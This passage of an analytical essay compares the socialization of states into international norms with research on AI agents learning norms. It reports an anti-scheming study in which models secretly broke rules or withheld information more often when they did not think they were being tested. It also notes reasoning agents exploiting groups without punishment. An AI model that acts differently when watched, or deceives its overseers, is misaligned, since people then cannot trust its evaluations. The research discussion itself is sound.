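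Poland followed after the Law and Justice party won both the presidency and parliament in 2015. The party lacked the votes to amend the constitution, so it violated it by refusing to seat three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 it forced out Supreme Court judges by lowering their retirement age, then reinstated them after the EU's Court of Justice intervened. In 2021 the reshaped tribunal ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with Poland's constitution.

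The EU began Article 7 proceedings against Hungary and Poland, but each promised to protect the other, so suspending either country's voting rights was impossible. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier attribute the weakness of sanctions against democratic backsliding to the threat's lack of credibility. Withholding money gave the EU more leverage. It held back pandemic recovery funds from both governments, and in December 2022 it suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's other funding. The governments made some concessions to get money released but kept control of the institutions they cared about most.

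Other new members had lost the same reward without going as far. In 2012, a new Romanian government tried to remove the president and weaken the constitutional court, but partly backed down within weeks under EU pressure. Slovenia's Janez Janša put pressure on the media and lost the 2022 election. Robert Fico's government in Slovakia abolished the special prosecutor's office for corruption in 2024, but it has needed opposition votes to change the constitution. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have mostly had coalition governments, and their fear of Russia gives them a strong reason to stay on good terms with the West. Hungary differs most clearly in that a single party had enough seats to rewrite all the rules.

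Voters have since removed both governments. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023. Within three months the Commission agreed to release the frozen funds, and in May 2024 it closed the Article 7 case. Poland's laws had hardly changed, because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, blocked the changes. The EU was rewarding a change of leaders and the new leaders' stated intentions. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda in August 2025, also had Law and Justice's support.

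In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz on 12 April 2026 and won more than two-thirds of the seats, ending Orbán's sixteen years in power. Magyar, who belonged to Fidesz's inner circle until 2024, promised to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, restore the independence of the courts and recover the frozen EU money. Unlike Tusk, he has the votes to change the constitution. But his early reforms are hard to interpret, because the frozen money once again gives the EU a large reward to offer for compliance. Corruption and a weak economy mattered greatly in the campaign, so the result does not show that most Hungarians had internalized a norm of judicial independence.

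### Lost beliefs or lost officials

Hungary's backsliding began six years after it joined the EU and Poland's began after eleven, and most of the countries that joined with them did not follow. This counts against a simple version of the explanation that nobody had internalized the norms and governments dropped them once they were safely inside. If every government had been pretending, more of them should have stopped at about the same time.

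Another explanation is that the officials and politicians who had accepted the norms lost power to others who had not. Kohl's defeat brought a European norm into German law, and an election can just as easily remove one by replacing a few hundred people in office.

Orbán does not fit this explanation. He was prime minister from 1998 to 2002, when Hungary joined NATO and negotiated its entry to the EU, and Fidesz belonged to an international federation of liberal parties until 2000, so he had long been exposed to liberal democratic norms. Either he complied for the benefits, or he believed in liberal democracy and later stopped. His later conduct is consistent with both. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Law and Justice, was not a newcomer either. He had been prime minister in 2006 and 2007, but an unstable coalition limited what he could do.

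Turnover explains more about the people below them. Both governments went to great trouble to replace judges, which they would not have needed to do if the judges had been ready to rule as they wished. Many Polish judges resisted. They referred cases to the Court of Justice and faced disciplinary proceedings for it. In January 2020 they marched through Warsaw in their robes with colleagues from other European countries. They were defending their own jobs as well as a norm, but a judge who cared only about a career could have done better by keeping quiet. This resistance by a profession, rather than a government, is some of the best evidence in the region that people had internalized a norm.

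Replacing officials also makes a norm difficult to restore. Poland now has more than two thousand judges who were appointed or promoted through a council that Law and Justice had brought under political control. Many of them have known no other system. Leaving them in place preserves the result of the earlier breach, but if a new government removed them all at once, it too would be dismissing judges because of who had appointed them.

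## Statistical tests across states and experiments with soldiers

Researchers tend to study countries where something notable happened, such as Slovakia, Hungary and Ukraine. A statistical study can reduce this bias by including every state with usable data, even those whose policies never changed. But it loses much of the detail, because it represents each government's outlook with one number a year.

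### Measuring whether states grow alike

Many of these studies use votes in the UN General Assembly, where nearly every state votes on the same resolutions, and compare governments two at a time. One common method scores a yes vote as 1, an abstention as 2 and a no vote as 3. The researcher adds up the differences between the two governments over a year and calculates

S = 1 − 2 × (sum of differences ÷ largest possible sum)

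S is 1 for governments that always vote alike and −1 for governments that always take opposite sides. In an invented example, two governments agree on seven of ten resolutions. On two more, one votes yes and the other abstains, and on the last they take opposite sides. The differences add up to 4 out of a possible 20, so S is 0.6.

If the Assembly drops the last resolution the next year and takes up one that both governments support, S rises to 0.8, although neither government has changed its mind. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten dealt with this problem in 2017 by treating resolutions that return each year with nearly the same wording as fixed points for comparison.

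To measure respect for human rights, coders read the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and grade each country on abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. These grades measure conduct more directly than votes do, but they depend on how thoroughly the reports' writers looked for abuses.

### The selection effect

States that join an organization usually differed from other states before they joined. The figures in this invented example are the average similarity of two groups of states to an organization's existing members.

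| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that join | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| States that stay out | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

These figures show no effect of membership. The joiners and the outsiders both moved by 0.1, and the gap of 0.2 between them existed from the start. A researcher who looked only at the later figures would wrongly attribute that gap to membership, and one who followed only the joiners would wrongly attribute their change of 0.1 to it.

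If the outsiders had stayed at 0.4, the gap would have grown to 0.3, and the estimated effect would be 0.1. That estimate assumes that the joiners would also have stayed where they were if they had not joined. The assumption fails if a new government applies for membership as part of a wider turn towards the West, since its policies would probably have kept moving anyway.

*Democratization and International Organizations*, which covers 1965 to 2000, finds strong evidence that transitions to democracy prompt states to join international organizations, particularly those whose members are mostly democracies. It also finds that democratizing states were less likely to slide back towards autocracy if they had joined a relatively democratic organization. Membership may have made it harder for leaders to reverse their reforms. But leaders who intend to reverse them have less reason to join, so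 selection could also explain part of this result.

### Shared memberships

In *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, Bearce and Bondanella (2007) tested whether pairs of states that belong to the same organizations develop more similar interests. They counted only organizations with a formal structure. They found strong statistical support for convergence, both worldwide and within regions. The pattern fitted a slow process better than a quick response to new information.

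Strong statistical support makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the effect is large or that persuasion caused it. Members of an organization often agree in advance how to vote, so they can vote alike while still disagreeing in private.

Stacy Bondanella, who later published as Taninchev, went on to ask what kind of organization has this effect. In *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence* (Taninchev 2015), she argues that states' interests should converge more where officials from different countries have more contact, because they have more chances to persuade one another. If so, the ASEAN Regional Forum's annual one-day meeting of ministers should have changed little. Johnston reported changes mainly among the few officials who did the Forum's regular work, which fits this argument.

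Brian Greenhill's *The Company You Keep* (2010) applied a similar idea to human rights. According to The Journalist's Resource, it used data on abuses in 137 countries between 1982 and 2000. Greenhill calculated how well a country's fellow members in international organizations respected human rights, and found that the country's own record later moved in the same direction. In *Norm Transmission in International Organizations* (2012), he calls this a strong convergence effect and says it remained after he excluded the organizations most directly concerned with human rights.

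That last check makes coercion by the organizations a less likely explanation, because a body that deals with fisheries or postal services has no power to punish torture. Greenhill attributes the convergence to socialization but leaves open whether it worked through social pressure or persuasion. Neighbours tend to join the same organizations, so their human rights records could also improve together for reasons unrelated to their meetings, as when much of Latin America returned to civilian rule in the 1980s. A statistical model can control for some of these shared regional trends, but seldom all of them.

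### Treaties without improvement

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a bleaker conclusion about treaties. Using data from 1976 to 1999, they compared governments' ratification of human rights treaties with later repression, which they graded on a five-point scale. Governments that had ratified more treaties did not treat their citizens better afterwards, and some estimates suggested they treated them worse. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this a paradox of empty promises. Repressive governments could ratify a treaty to gain approval because nobody would enforce it.

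The same study found that human rights practices were better in countries whose citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organizations. Those groups could use the treaties' language against a government whether or not it had signed in good faith. This resembles the domestic pressure Checkel described, in which a government gives in without internalizing the norm.

Selection may work in the opposite direction here. If governments ratify when they face criticism for abuses, the treaties will appear to make repression worse. The measure of repression may also be flawed. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter, so a government could receive the same grade in 1999 as in 1979 despite behaving better. After correcting for this, he found that respect for human rights had improved over time and, in later work, that ratification was associated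 with better conduct. The original result is less secure than it once looked, although Fariss's correction does not show that the treaties caused the improvement.

### Speeches after joining the European Union

Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2022), in *Do intergovernmental organizations have a socialization effect on member state preferences?*, used speeches instead of votes to measure states' preferences. Each September, leaders or senior ministers address the General Assembly in its General Debate. Diplomats from EU countries told the researchers that governments write these speeches alone, but that the diplomats coordinate votes on almost every issue and meet every morning while the Assembly is in session. A German official described how EU governments put pressure on Cyprus when it wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia.

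Chelotti and his co-authors scored the speeches with Wordscores, a method that places texts on a scale between two reference texts. They used the EU's speech at one end and Russia's at the other, then repeated the scoring with the United States' speech in place of Russia's. Suppose a word occurs nine times per thousand words in the EU's speech and once per thousand in Russia's. If the EU's end of the scale is 1 and Russia's is −1, the word scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A country's score is the average score of the words in its speech. Most words are equally common in all the speeches, so countries' scores lie close together, and the researchers multiplied them by 100.

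They covered 162 countries from 1971 to 2014, and also analysed 41 European countries separately. Their model compares each country with its own past and removes changes that affected all countries in the same year, so the pattern in the invented table would not appear as an effect of membership. The figures below show how far countries moved towards the EU's end of the scale at each stage. An asterisk marks estimates statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

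| Stage | EU–Russia, all countries | EU–US, all countries | EU–Russia, Europe | EU–US, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.130* | 0.092* | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Official candidate | 0.104 | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.178* |
| Member | 0.216* | 0.201* | 0.296* | 0.375* |

Membership has a moderate effect, between a third and a half of the model's typical error in predicting a country's score. The timing of the effect matters more for the theory. The largest estimates are for members, and Chelotti and colleagues found no drift away from the EU in later years. On the Russian scale, members kept moving towards the EU. If governments had moved towards the EU to gain admission, they should instead have moved furthest before accession and drifted back later.

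The difference between the stages is less certain than the researchers suggest. On the Russian scale for all countries, the estimates for members and applicants differ by 0.086, and each has a standard error of about 0.065. Some of the movement may well have begun before accession.

In 1995, the central and eastern European applicants to the EU endorsed only about a quarter of the EU foreign policy declarations they were invited to support, and in 2003 they sided with the United States over Iraq. After ten countries joined the EU in 2004, their speeches dealt less with regional security and more with development, climate change and gender equality. The ten had begun to give more time to the subjects that older members favoured before they joined, but they caught up with the EU's six founders only after accession.

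However, a foreign ministry can adopt the EU's vocabulary without adopting its priorities. The EU's own speech is also an awkward reference text, because member governments comment on the draft and, until 2010, the country holding the rotating presidency delivered it. New members therefore help write the text that researchers compare their speeches with, so the speeches could become more alike partly because the EU's had moved toward theirs. The data end in 2014, before Law and Justice returned to power in Poland and before most of Hungary's quarrels with the EU over Russia.

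These results fit Jeffrey Lewis's interviews with ambassadors in Brussels, who learned through constant contact to look for agreement. They may differ from Kelley's finding that argument alone rarely changed laws on minorities because a paragraph on climate change in a September speech meets far less opposition at home than a citizenship law.

### Liberian soldiers and two norms in conflict

In April 1979, Liberia's president, William Tolbert, ordered soldiers to fire on a crowd protesting a planned increase in the price of rice. They obeyed, and more than forty people died. The United States had been training the Liberian army for eighteen years, teaching it to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders, but Tolbert's order made it impossible to do both.

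After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, the United States rebuilt the country's army from scratch. Joyce's *Soldiers' Dilemma* (2022) reports a survey experiment on what the army's soldiers would think if the same conflict arose again. An earlier draft, *Mixed Messages* (2021), describes the design in detail. Joyce selected 270 soldiers, about 15 per cent of the army, at random from unit rosters across the country, and a Liberian survey firm interviewed them in December 2017.

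Chance decided which soldiers heard a story about a conflict between the two norms. In the story, a tariff increase leads to a strike and street protests. The police are coping, but the president orders the army to stop the protests and the military commander refuses. The soldiers then chose the statement closest to their own view:

- The order was illegal, and the army was right not to intervene.
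- The order was legal, and the army should have intervened.
- It does not matter, as long as the army follows its commander's orders and sticks together.

The other soldiers answered a question about peacekeeping instead. Both groups then said how much they agreed that the army should put the people's security above the government's. They also answered questions about democracy and military rule.

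Soldiers who heard the story were almost a quarter of a point less willing, on a four-point scale, to put the people first, which American policy assumes well-trained soldiers will do. This group was also about twice as likely to choose the answer that put unity first as the other group was to choose the matching answer about peacekeeping. Joyce concludes that when the two norms conflict, soldiers fall back on a third, cohesion, meaning loyalty to their unit, the army and its shared goals. Support for democracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

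Because Joyce assigned the story at random, the soldiers' earlier beliefs are unlikely to explain the difference in their support for human rights. The evidence on cohesion is weaker, because the two groups answered different questions. Soldiers who chose unity were not choosing to attack the protesters, since the commander in the story had refused to send troops. Joyce found some more support when she asked the soldiers what the army's motto, "A force for good", meant to them. Those who had heard the story mentioned unity or permanence more often, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

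### What the American training did

The army had recruited its soldiers in eight groups. The first three received the full American programme, the next two part of it and the last three none, partly by design and partly because the money ran out. Among soldiers who had not heard the story, those from the earlier groups expressed more support for human rights and democracy. The main training had ended about nine years before, although American advisers had kept visiting. The soldiers therefore seem to have kept beliefs they learned from a foreign sponsor, at least judging by what they told an interviewer.

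But the story reduced support for human rights most clearly among soldiers with American training. Joyce suggests that training and long service had also tied these soldiers more closely to the army. They had more to lose if it split, and more of them held posts where they would give the orders.

Joyce did not assign the training at random. The soldiers who received the most training had also served longest and enlisted soonest after the war. Only 49 of the 270 had received none, so the comparison between trained and untrained soldiers is imprecise. In a lecture at Boston College, Joyce said that American training "made soldiers less willing to prioritize human rights", according to The Heights' *Joyce Examines U.S. Military Training's Impact on International Human Rights*. The experiment does not support a claim that broad. Trained soldiers were more supportive of human rights until they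 heard about the conflict, and nobody knows how long the drop in support lasted.

The soldiers' teachers were also unsure which norm came first. Some instructors in Liberia taught recruits to refuse illegal orders, but a Defense Department official told Joyce that American advice elsewhere on handling such orders amounted to "54 different answers". Joyce recommends telling trainees openly which norm comes first. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, she adds that training can impart liberal norms but that weak states also need institutions to regulate their armies. At the time of the survey, Liberia's army had no working system of military justice, so a soldier who doubted an order had no reliable way to find out whether it was legal.

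When Joyce asked two Liberian officers what they would do if the norms conflicted, they answered "Egypt", meaning the Egyptian army's refusal to fire on protesters in 2011. Two years later, that army overthrew an elected government, and human rights abuses then rose sharply.

The diplomats Johnston studied faced a milder version of this conflict in Beijing in 1997, when they kept to the army's position while its officers watched. The interviews and the experiment both indicate that a person can accept a new norm and still set it aside when an older loyalty is at stake.

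*Intrinsic Social Incentives in State and Nonstate Armed Groups* gives a different picture of how that loyalty develops. More than 500 ex-combatants from four armed forces in Nepal, Ivory Coast and Iraqi Kurdistan played two games in which each player could keep a benefit or contribute to the group. Among former members of non-state groups, those who had served longer gave more to their comrades, but former soldiers of state armies showed no such pattern.

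The study's explanation is that non-state groups have more reason to invest in teaching loyalty. This fits poorly with Joyce's suggestion that training and long service strengthened cohesion in a state army, although giving to comrades in a game is not the same as wanting an army to stay united. The selection problem also applies to length of service, because fighters who cared little for their comrades may have left the non-state groups early. Service would then seem to have changed those who stayed, even if it had not.

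### What an average can hide

Suppose 100 states join an organization and ten of them move 0.3 closer to its norms, while the other ninety don't change. The average change is 0.03. If unrelated events also push each state's score up or down by about 0.2, the margin of error on that average is roughly 0.04. A researcher would report no clear effect, even though ten states had changed a great deal. An average of zero could also mean that half the members had moved closer and half had moved away.

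Theories of persuasion predict this kind of unevenness. Few states meet all of Johnston's conditions for persuasion at once, so a small average effect does not contradict his account. Researchers can look for the states that do meet them but should name those states before seeing the results, because in a large enough data set some group of states will appear to have changed by chance.

Interviews have the opposite weakness. Johnston had good reasons to choose China, but nobody knows how many other delegations attended similar meetings without changing their views. Statistics can help answer that question, but they usually give every state equal weight. China counts as one of the 162 countries in the study of speeches, yet its decision on nuclear testing matters more to the test ban than the decisions of a hundred states without nuclear weapons.

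## AI systems as newcomers to human norms

Researchers cannot test what China would have done in Geneva in 1980 without American rewards, but they can run something close to that experiment with AI systems. They can put the same newcomer into many communities, choose each community's norms and decide whether anyone punishes a breach. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. An agent runs such a model in a loop. The model receives a description of its situation, selects an action, receives the result and selects again.

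Words such as "learn" and "object" describe what these agents do and leave open whether they believe anything. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, warn that a different process may produce human-like behaviour in a machine, and that such behaviour is no reason to assume the machine has human intentions or moral commitments. Researchers who study states also struggle to infer beliefs from behaviour, but they can at least assume that diplomats have beliefs.

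### Inferring a hidden norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out a rule that nobody tells it. The agent enters a simulated place, such as a café or a post office, as a newcomer. The place is laid out as a grid, and the newcomer has two errands there, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The same norm applies to all six to ten members of the community, including the newcomer. The other members follow scripts, and at least one of them breaks the norm so that the newcomer can see what happens. A red X marks any offender for one turn, and the newcomer loses points if it is the offender.

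The researchers wrote 50 norms in four families. Twelve concern access, such as a door that nobody may use as an exit. Eleven concern procedure, such as the direction in which people walk round the room. Sixteen make agents coordinate by queuing in a particular shape, such as a zigzag, and eleven allocate shared resources, such as seats reserved for one group. All the norms are deliberately arbitrary because a model has already read about ordinary manners, and a test that used those could not separate learning from recall.

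The newcomer has 200 turns to act, watch and write a note on what it thinks the norm is. The researchers then freeze the note and give the newcomer new trials, some in the same room and some in one it has not seen. They arrange each trial so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes both errands without a violation. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the rates for the four families come from the familiar room.

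| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, familiar room | All, new room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human attempt (25 norms) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

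Opus 5, Anthropic's model, completed 95.7 per cent of its errands in the familiar room, so its main difficulty was the norm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its success rate once the researchers told it the rule. Four smaller models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent, and the weaker models also lengthened everyone else's journeys by getting in the way. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, and the table shows the best of about four attempts at each norm, so it somewhat overstates typical human performance. Li and colleagues included the human scores mainly to show that the puzzles can be solved.

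The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after they were penalized themselves, less after another agent was, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another group. It then saw other agents do so 173 times without a penalty, but revised the belief only when its own move drew one. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. Chinese nuclear exporters likewise learned much of what other suppliers considered acceptable by attending meetings. A newcomer that notices a rule only after breaking it causes its hosts much more trouble than one that learns by watching.

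The researchers also trained a small model further on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version's score rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still made little use of other agents' conduct. The model had only four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Leading models are far larger, so the result provides little evidence of what a major developer could achieve. The test was easier than real life in other respects, because the norm never changed and every breach brought an immediate, public penalty, whereas diplomats usually have to guess what caused disapproval.

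### Copying what nobody requires

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) gave a newcomer a reason to learn the group's norm. Three agents answer difficult examination questions and can compare their reasoning before they settle on an answer. The two established members share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its message follows the norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, answers more questions correctly when the others share their reasoning. The 48 norms are again arbitrary. One requires a check mark in every message, and another replaces "therefore" with "plok".

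A newcomer that only kept a record of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. They then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to study the members' messages and edit the newcomer's messages before they were sent. The most successful design edited each message to resemble the members' messages without ever stating a rule, and with it the newcomer followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average.

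Some of the results suggest that the modules were matching patterns. Averaged over the designs, they followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, about 61 per cent of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17 per cent. One module, running on the model Qwen3 8B, began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" in 62 per cent of rounds. It followed an identical rule with the word "zorbax" in fewer than 2 per cent, although anyone who understood the first rule could have followed the second.

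The researchers then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. In a community whose norm was to include a smiley face, for example, one member might also write everything in lower case. The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. One module, whose community's norm required only a single symbol, wrote itself a rule requiring that symbol and three of the habits. This is close to what Johnston calls mimicking, since the newcomer copies established members without knowing which of their practices count, as a delegation in its first year at Geneva might.

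Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which they copy less when copying has a downside. To see whether the modules would do the same, the researchers limited replies to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that could tell habits from norms would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Nearly all the modules got worse at both the norm and the examination questions, and Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model the researchers tried inside the modules, lost more than half its performance on each. The researchers conclude that current models imitate behaviour without recognizing what a community enforces. Part of the drop may have come from replies running over the word limit, since the same modules did badly at norms about length.

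The conclusion also looks too broad for stronger models. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. Using norms it had already solved made the test easier, but indiscriminate copying may still be a weakness of small models and particular designs more than of language models in general.

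### A large society with little mutual adaptation

Both experiments put one newcomer into a community that the designers had scripted or instructed. On Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that these agents were changing one another. They defined socialization as any change in an agent's observable behaviour that came from sustained interaction on the site. Their data cover 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents up to 8 February, less than two weeks after the site opened.

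The researchers turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects lie close together. For every agent with at least ten posts, they compared the earlier half of its posts with the later half. Most agents had moved only a little, and the busiest had moved least. Agents were as likely to have moved away from the site's average as towards it.

The researchers also tested whether agents responded to votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks, of ten posts for example, and located the most popular and the least popular 30 per cent of each block. If votes mattered, the agent's next block should lie closer to its popular posts and further from its unpopular ones. They measured this as

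net progress = change in distance from unpopular posts − change in distance from popular posts

If an agent's distance from its popular posts fell from 0.30 to 0.25 and its distance from its unpopular posts rose from 0.30 to 0.35, its net progress would be 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10. The real scores centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post did not draw an agent's later posts towards it either. The researchers also posted 45 requests for recommendations of influential members or notable posts. Fifteen requests received replies, but only one received a reply that named real accounts or posts.

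Li, Li and Zhou suggest that how an agent behaves on the site over time depends on its underlying model or its initial instructions. This is plausible because posting does not normally change a model's parameters, so an agent can learn from votes only if its software records them and shows them to the model later.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, found more signs of social life in a full month of data from the same site. They sorted the posts in 189 of its larger communities into clusters and had another model judge whether each cluster followed a recognizable convention. In 130 communities, at least one cluster did. A flood of automated posts for minting a digital token also provided a natural experiment. In communities unrelated to token trading, they found 886 posts that discussed the flood, 305 of which complained about it. Half of the communities that discussed the flood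 but received none of its posts also complained. They also report that agents, particularly popular ones, posted more after their best-received post.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li, Li and Zhou measured subject matter and wording, and a community can share a norm against spam while its members write about whatever they like. Likewise, the ambassadors in Brussels followed their committee's unwritten rules without agreeing about policy. But Feng and colleagues do not show that agents learned their norms on Moltbook. Language models were trained on years of complaints about spam on human forums, so the agents may well have brought this norm with them, which would make its appearance on the site a selection effect. The finding about popular posts is also open to doubt, because an agent whose best-received post happened to come early would have written most of its posts afterwards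 even if it had ignored the votes.

### Knowing a norm and keeping it at a cost

NormGym and *Reading the Room* mainly test whether a newcomer can recognize a norm. But a newcomer can recognize a norm and still not follow it, as Liberia's soldiers did when one conflicted with loyalty to the army. Scores for learning norms do not measure how often this happens.

*Reading the Room* penalized useless habits. Following the norm brought the newcomer help with the questions, so it never had to choose between the norm and its own success. NormGym comes a little closer to posing that choice, because the shortest route always breaks the norm. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it usually took the longer route. But violations still carried a penalty, and a model that follows a rule in its instructions may only be obeying them without having internalized the rule, like an official who enforces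 a regulation because the minister ordered it.

A modified NormGym could separate these motives. Suppose complying takes three extra steps, each step deducts 1 point, and a violation deducts 5. An agent that cares only about points complies, because it loses 3 points instead of 5. If the researchers remove the penalty, the same agent should take the shortcut. An agent that still takes the longer route has some other reason, and the researchers could measure how strong that reason is by lengthening the detour to ten steps, then twenty. They would also have to leave the norm out of the agent's instructions, so that it could rely only on its own earlier experience.

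Few researchers have studied whether AI agents' compliance with a norm recovers after enforcement stops. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking in simulated societies, notes that the earlier studies it reviews measured cooperation only under enforcement. In one of them, which appears to be a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and a group that did not. Models trained to reason at length consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while the older GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions and cooperated. Better reasoning may therefore help a newcomer see more quickly both what a norm is and what it could gain by breaking it.

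Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, made cooperation costly in a different way. Twelve agents, in groups of four, played a game in which each received 10 tokens a round and could pay any number of them into a common fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four, so an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each one it paid in. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 16 tokens. If three gave everything and one gave nothing, the free-rider ended with 22 and the others with 12.

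After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what others usually gave and what one ought to give, to distinguish agents that merely matched their neighbours from those that reported a standard. Asking these questions also raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens across the four models tested. Discussion among the agents did more than the threat of losing partners to make low contributors conform.

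Muralidharan and colleagues then replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers that treated half the usual contribution as enough. When the newcomers joined after twenty rounds, the gap between them and the rest had almost closed five rounds later. When they joined after only ten, more of the gap remained. The newcomers therefore moved towards a norm that required them to give up tokens, but the agents could see one another's contributions, so the experiment did not test how newcomers behave when unobserved. Each original agent had also been given a number that set how much weight it should give to the group, and the main tests used small models that were already old by 2026.

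### What a model brings with it

The comparison with states is weakest at the point of entry. States arrive with territory to hold and governments that want to survive, and outsiders then try to change how they behave. A language model is first trained on human writing, and then its developer trains it further by rewarding the answers the developer prefers. By the time the model is deployed in a workplace or a forum, it has already absorbed many norms, and its developer is one of the socializers.

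Charlotte Epstein objects that socialization theory treats states as children. Her objection is weaker for AI systems, because developers form them before they enter society. The closest parallel among states is what Ikenberry and Kupchan call internal reconstruction, as in occupied Germany and Japan. The parallel is imperfect because the occupiers had to work with populations that remembered an earlier order.

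Early training can also make models less likely to follow later instructions. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that models broke clearly stated norms more often after extra training on unrelated bad advice and insecure computer code. Human writing also records what people have done as well as the norms they profess, and a newcomer can learn from both, as Japan did when it took up colonial conquest along with European law.

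It is unclear what would count as a reward for an AI system. Latvia's parliament changed a law because it wanted something that the Council of Europe could withhold. In AI training, the "reward" is a number used to adjust the model's parameters, and the model receives nothing it could save or spend. Training may give a model aims, though researchers disagree about how often this happens, and nobody can determine those aims from the reward. Conditionality, which explains much of the norm adoption in Eastern Europe, therefore has no exact counterpart in AI training.

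Role playing may fit AI models better. Developers and users give a model a role, such as a bank's assistant or a programmer's colleague, and it acts as someone in that role would. Officials who went through what Checkel calls Type I socialization behaved similarly. The theory predicts a weakness in this kind of socialization, which is that conduct can change when the role does, and this should apply to models too. But an official who changes jobs still remembers the old one, whereas a model given a new role may carry over nothing from the last conversation.

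### Conduct under test

Researchers judge states by decades of real decisions, and states know that others are watching most of the time, whereas developers judge a model largely by tests, which it may recognize as tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, examined this problem in September 2025 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to consult written principles against deception before acting. In their tests, covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

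After this training, however, the models more often mentioned in their written reasoning that someone might be testing them. The researchers then altered that reasoning to make the model more or less likely to treat the situation as a test. The model took covert actions less often when it thought it was being tested, and more often when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model expecting to be evaluated. Chinese diplomats also kept closer to the army's position when its officers were in the room, but Johnston could compare what they said there with what they had said elsewhere. Researchers have trouble making a similar comparison if a model can tell a test from ordinary use.

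This problem affects NormGym and *Reading the Room* less, because a model that recognizes a puzzle still has to solve it. It would be serious for the modified NormGym, because an agent that kept to the long route after the penalties ended might have internalized the norm or might have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see.

### Successors and copies

When China's arms control specialists retired, their colleagues and files remained. AI developers now replace their leading models every few months, and each replacement is a newcomer. What an agent has learned about a particular office or forum stays in its notes and stored conversations. The new model may read those notes, but it will tend to act on them differently.

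Notes can preserve a good deal. Opus 5 lost only four percentage points when it took its written note about the norm into an unfamiliar room. But a model can pass on a rule in a note more easily than it can pass on the willingness to follow that rule when doing so requires a sacrifice. To pass on that willingness, a developer would have to train the next model in the same norm and check that the training had worked. Otherwise the norm could disappear, as European norms sometimes did when an election changed a country's leaders. Unlike a new minister, a new model has no supporters who expect it to undo its predecessor's work, and the developer can try to keep what the last model did well.

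A state also contains people who disagree. Many of Poland's judges resisted their own government because their profession, and not only the cabinet, had adopted the norm of judicial independence. Thousands of copies of one AI model, by contrast, share the same parameters. Different instructions can make them behave differently, but a defect in training, or a successful correction, is likely to affect them all. A developer could in principle change every copy's conduct in an afternoon, far faster than anyone has changed the conduct of a foreign ministry.

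### When other agents do the socializing

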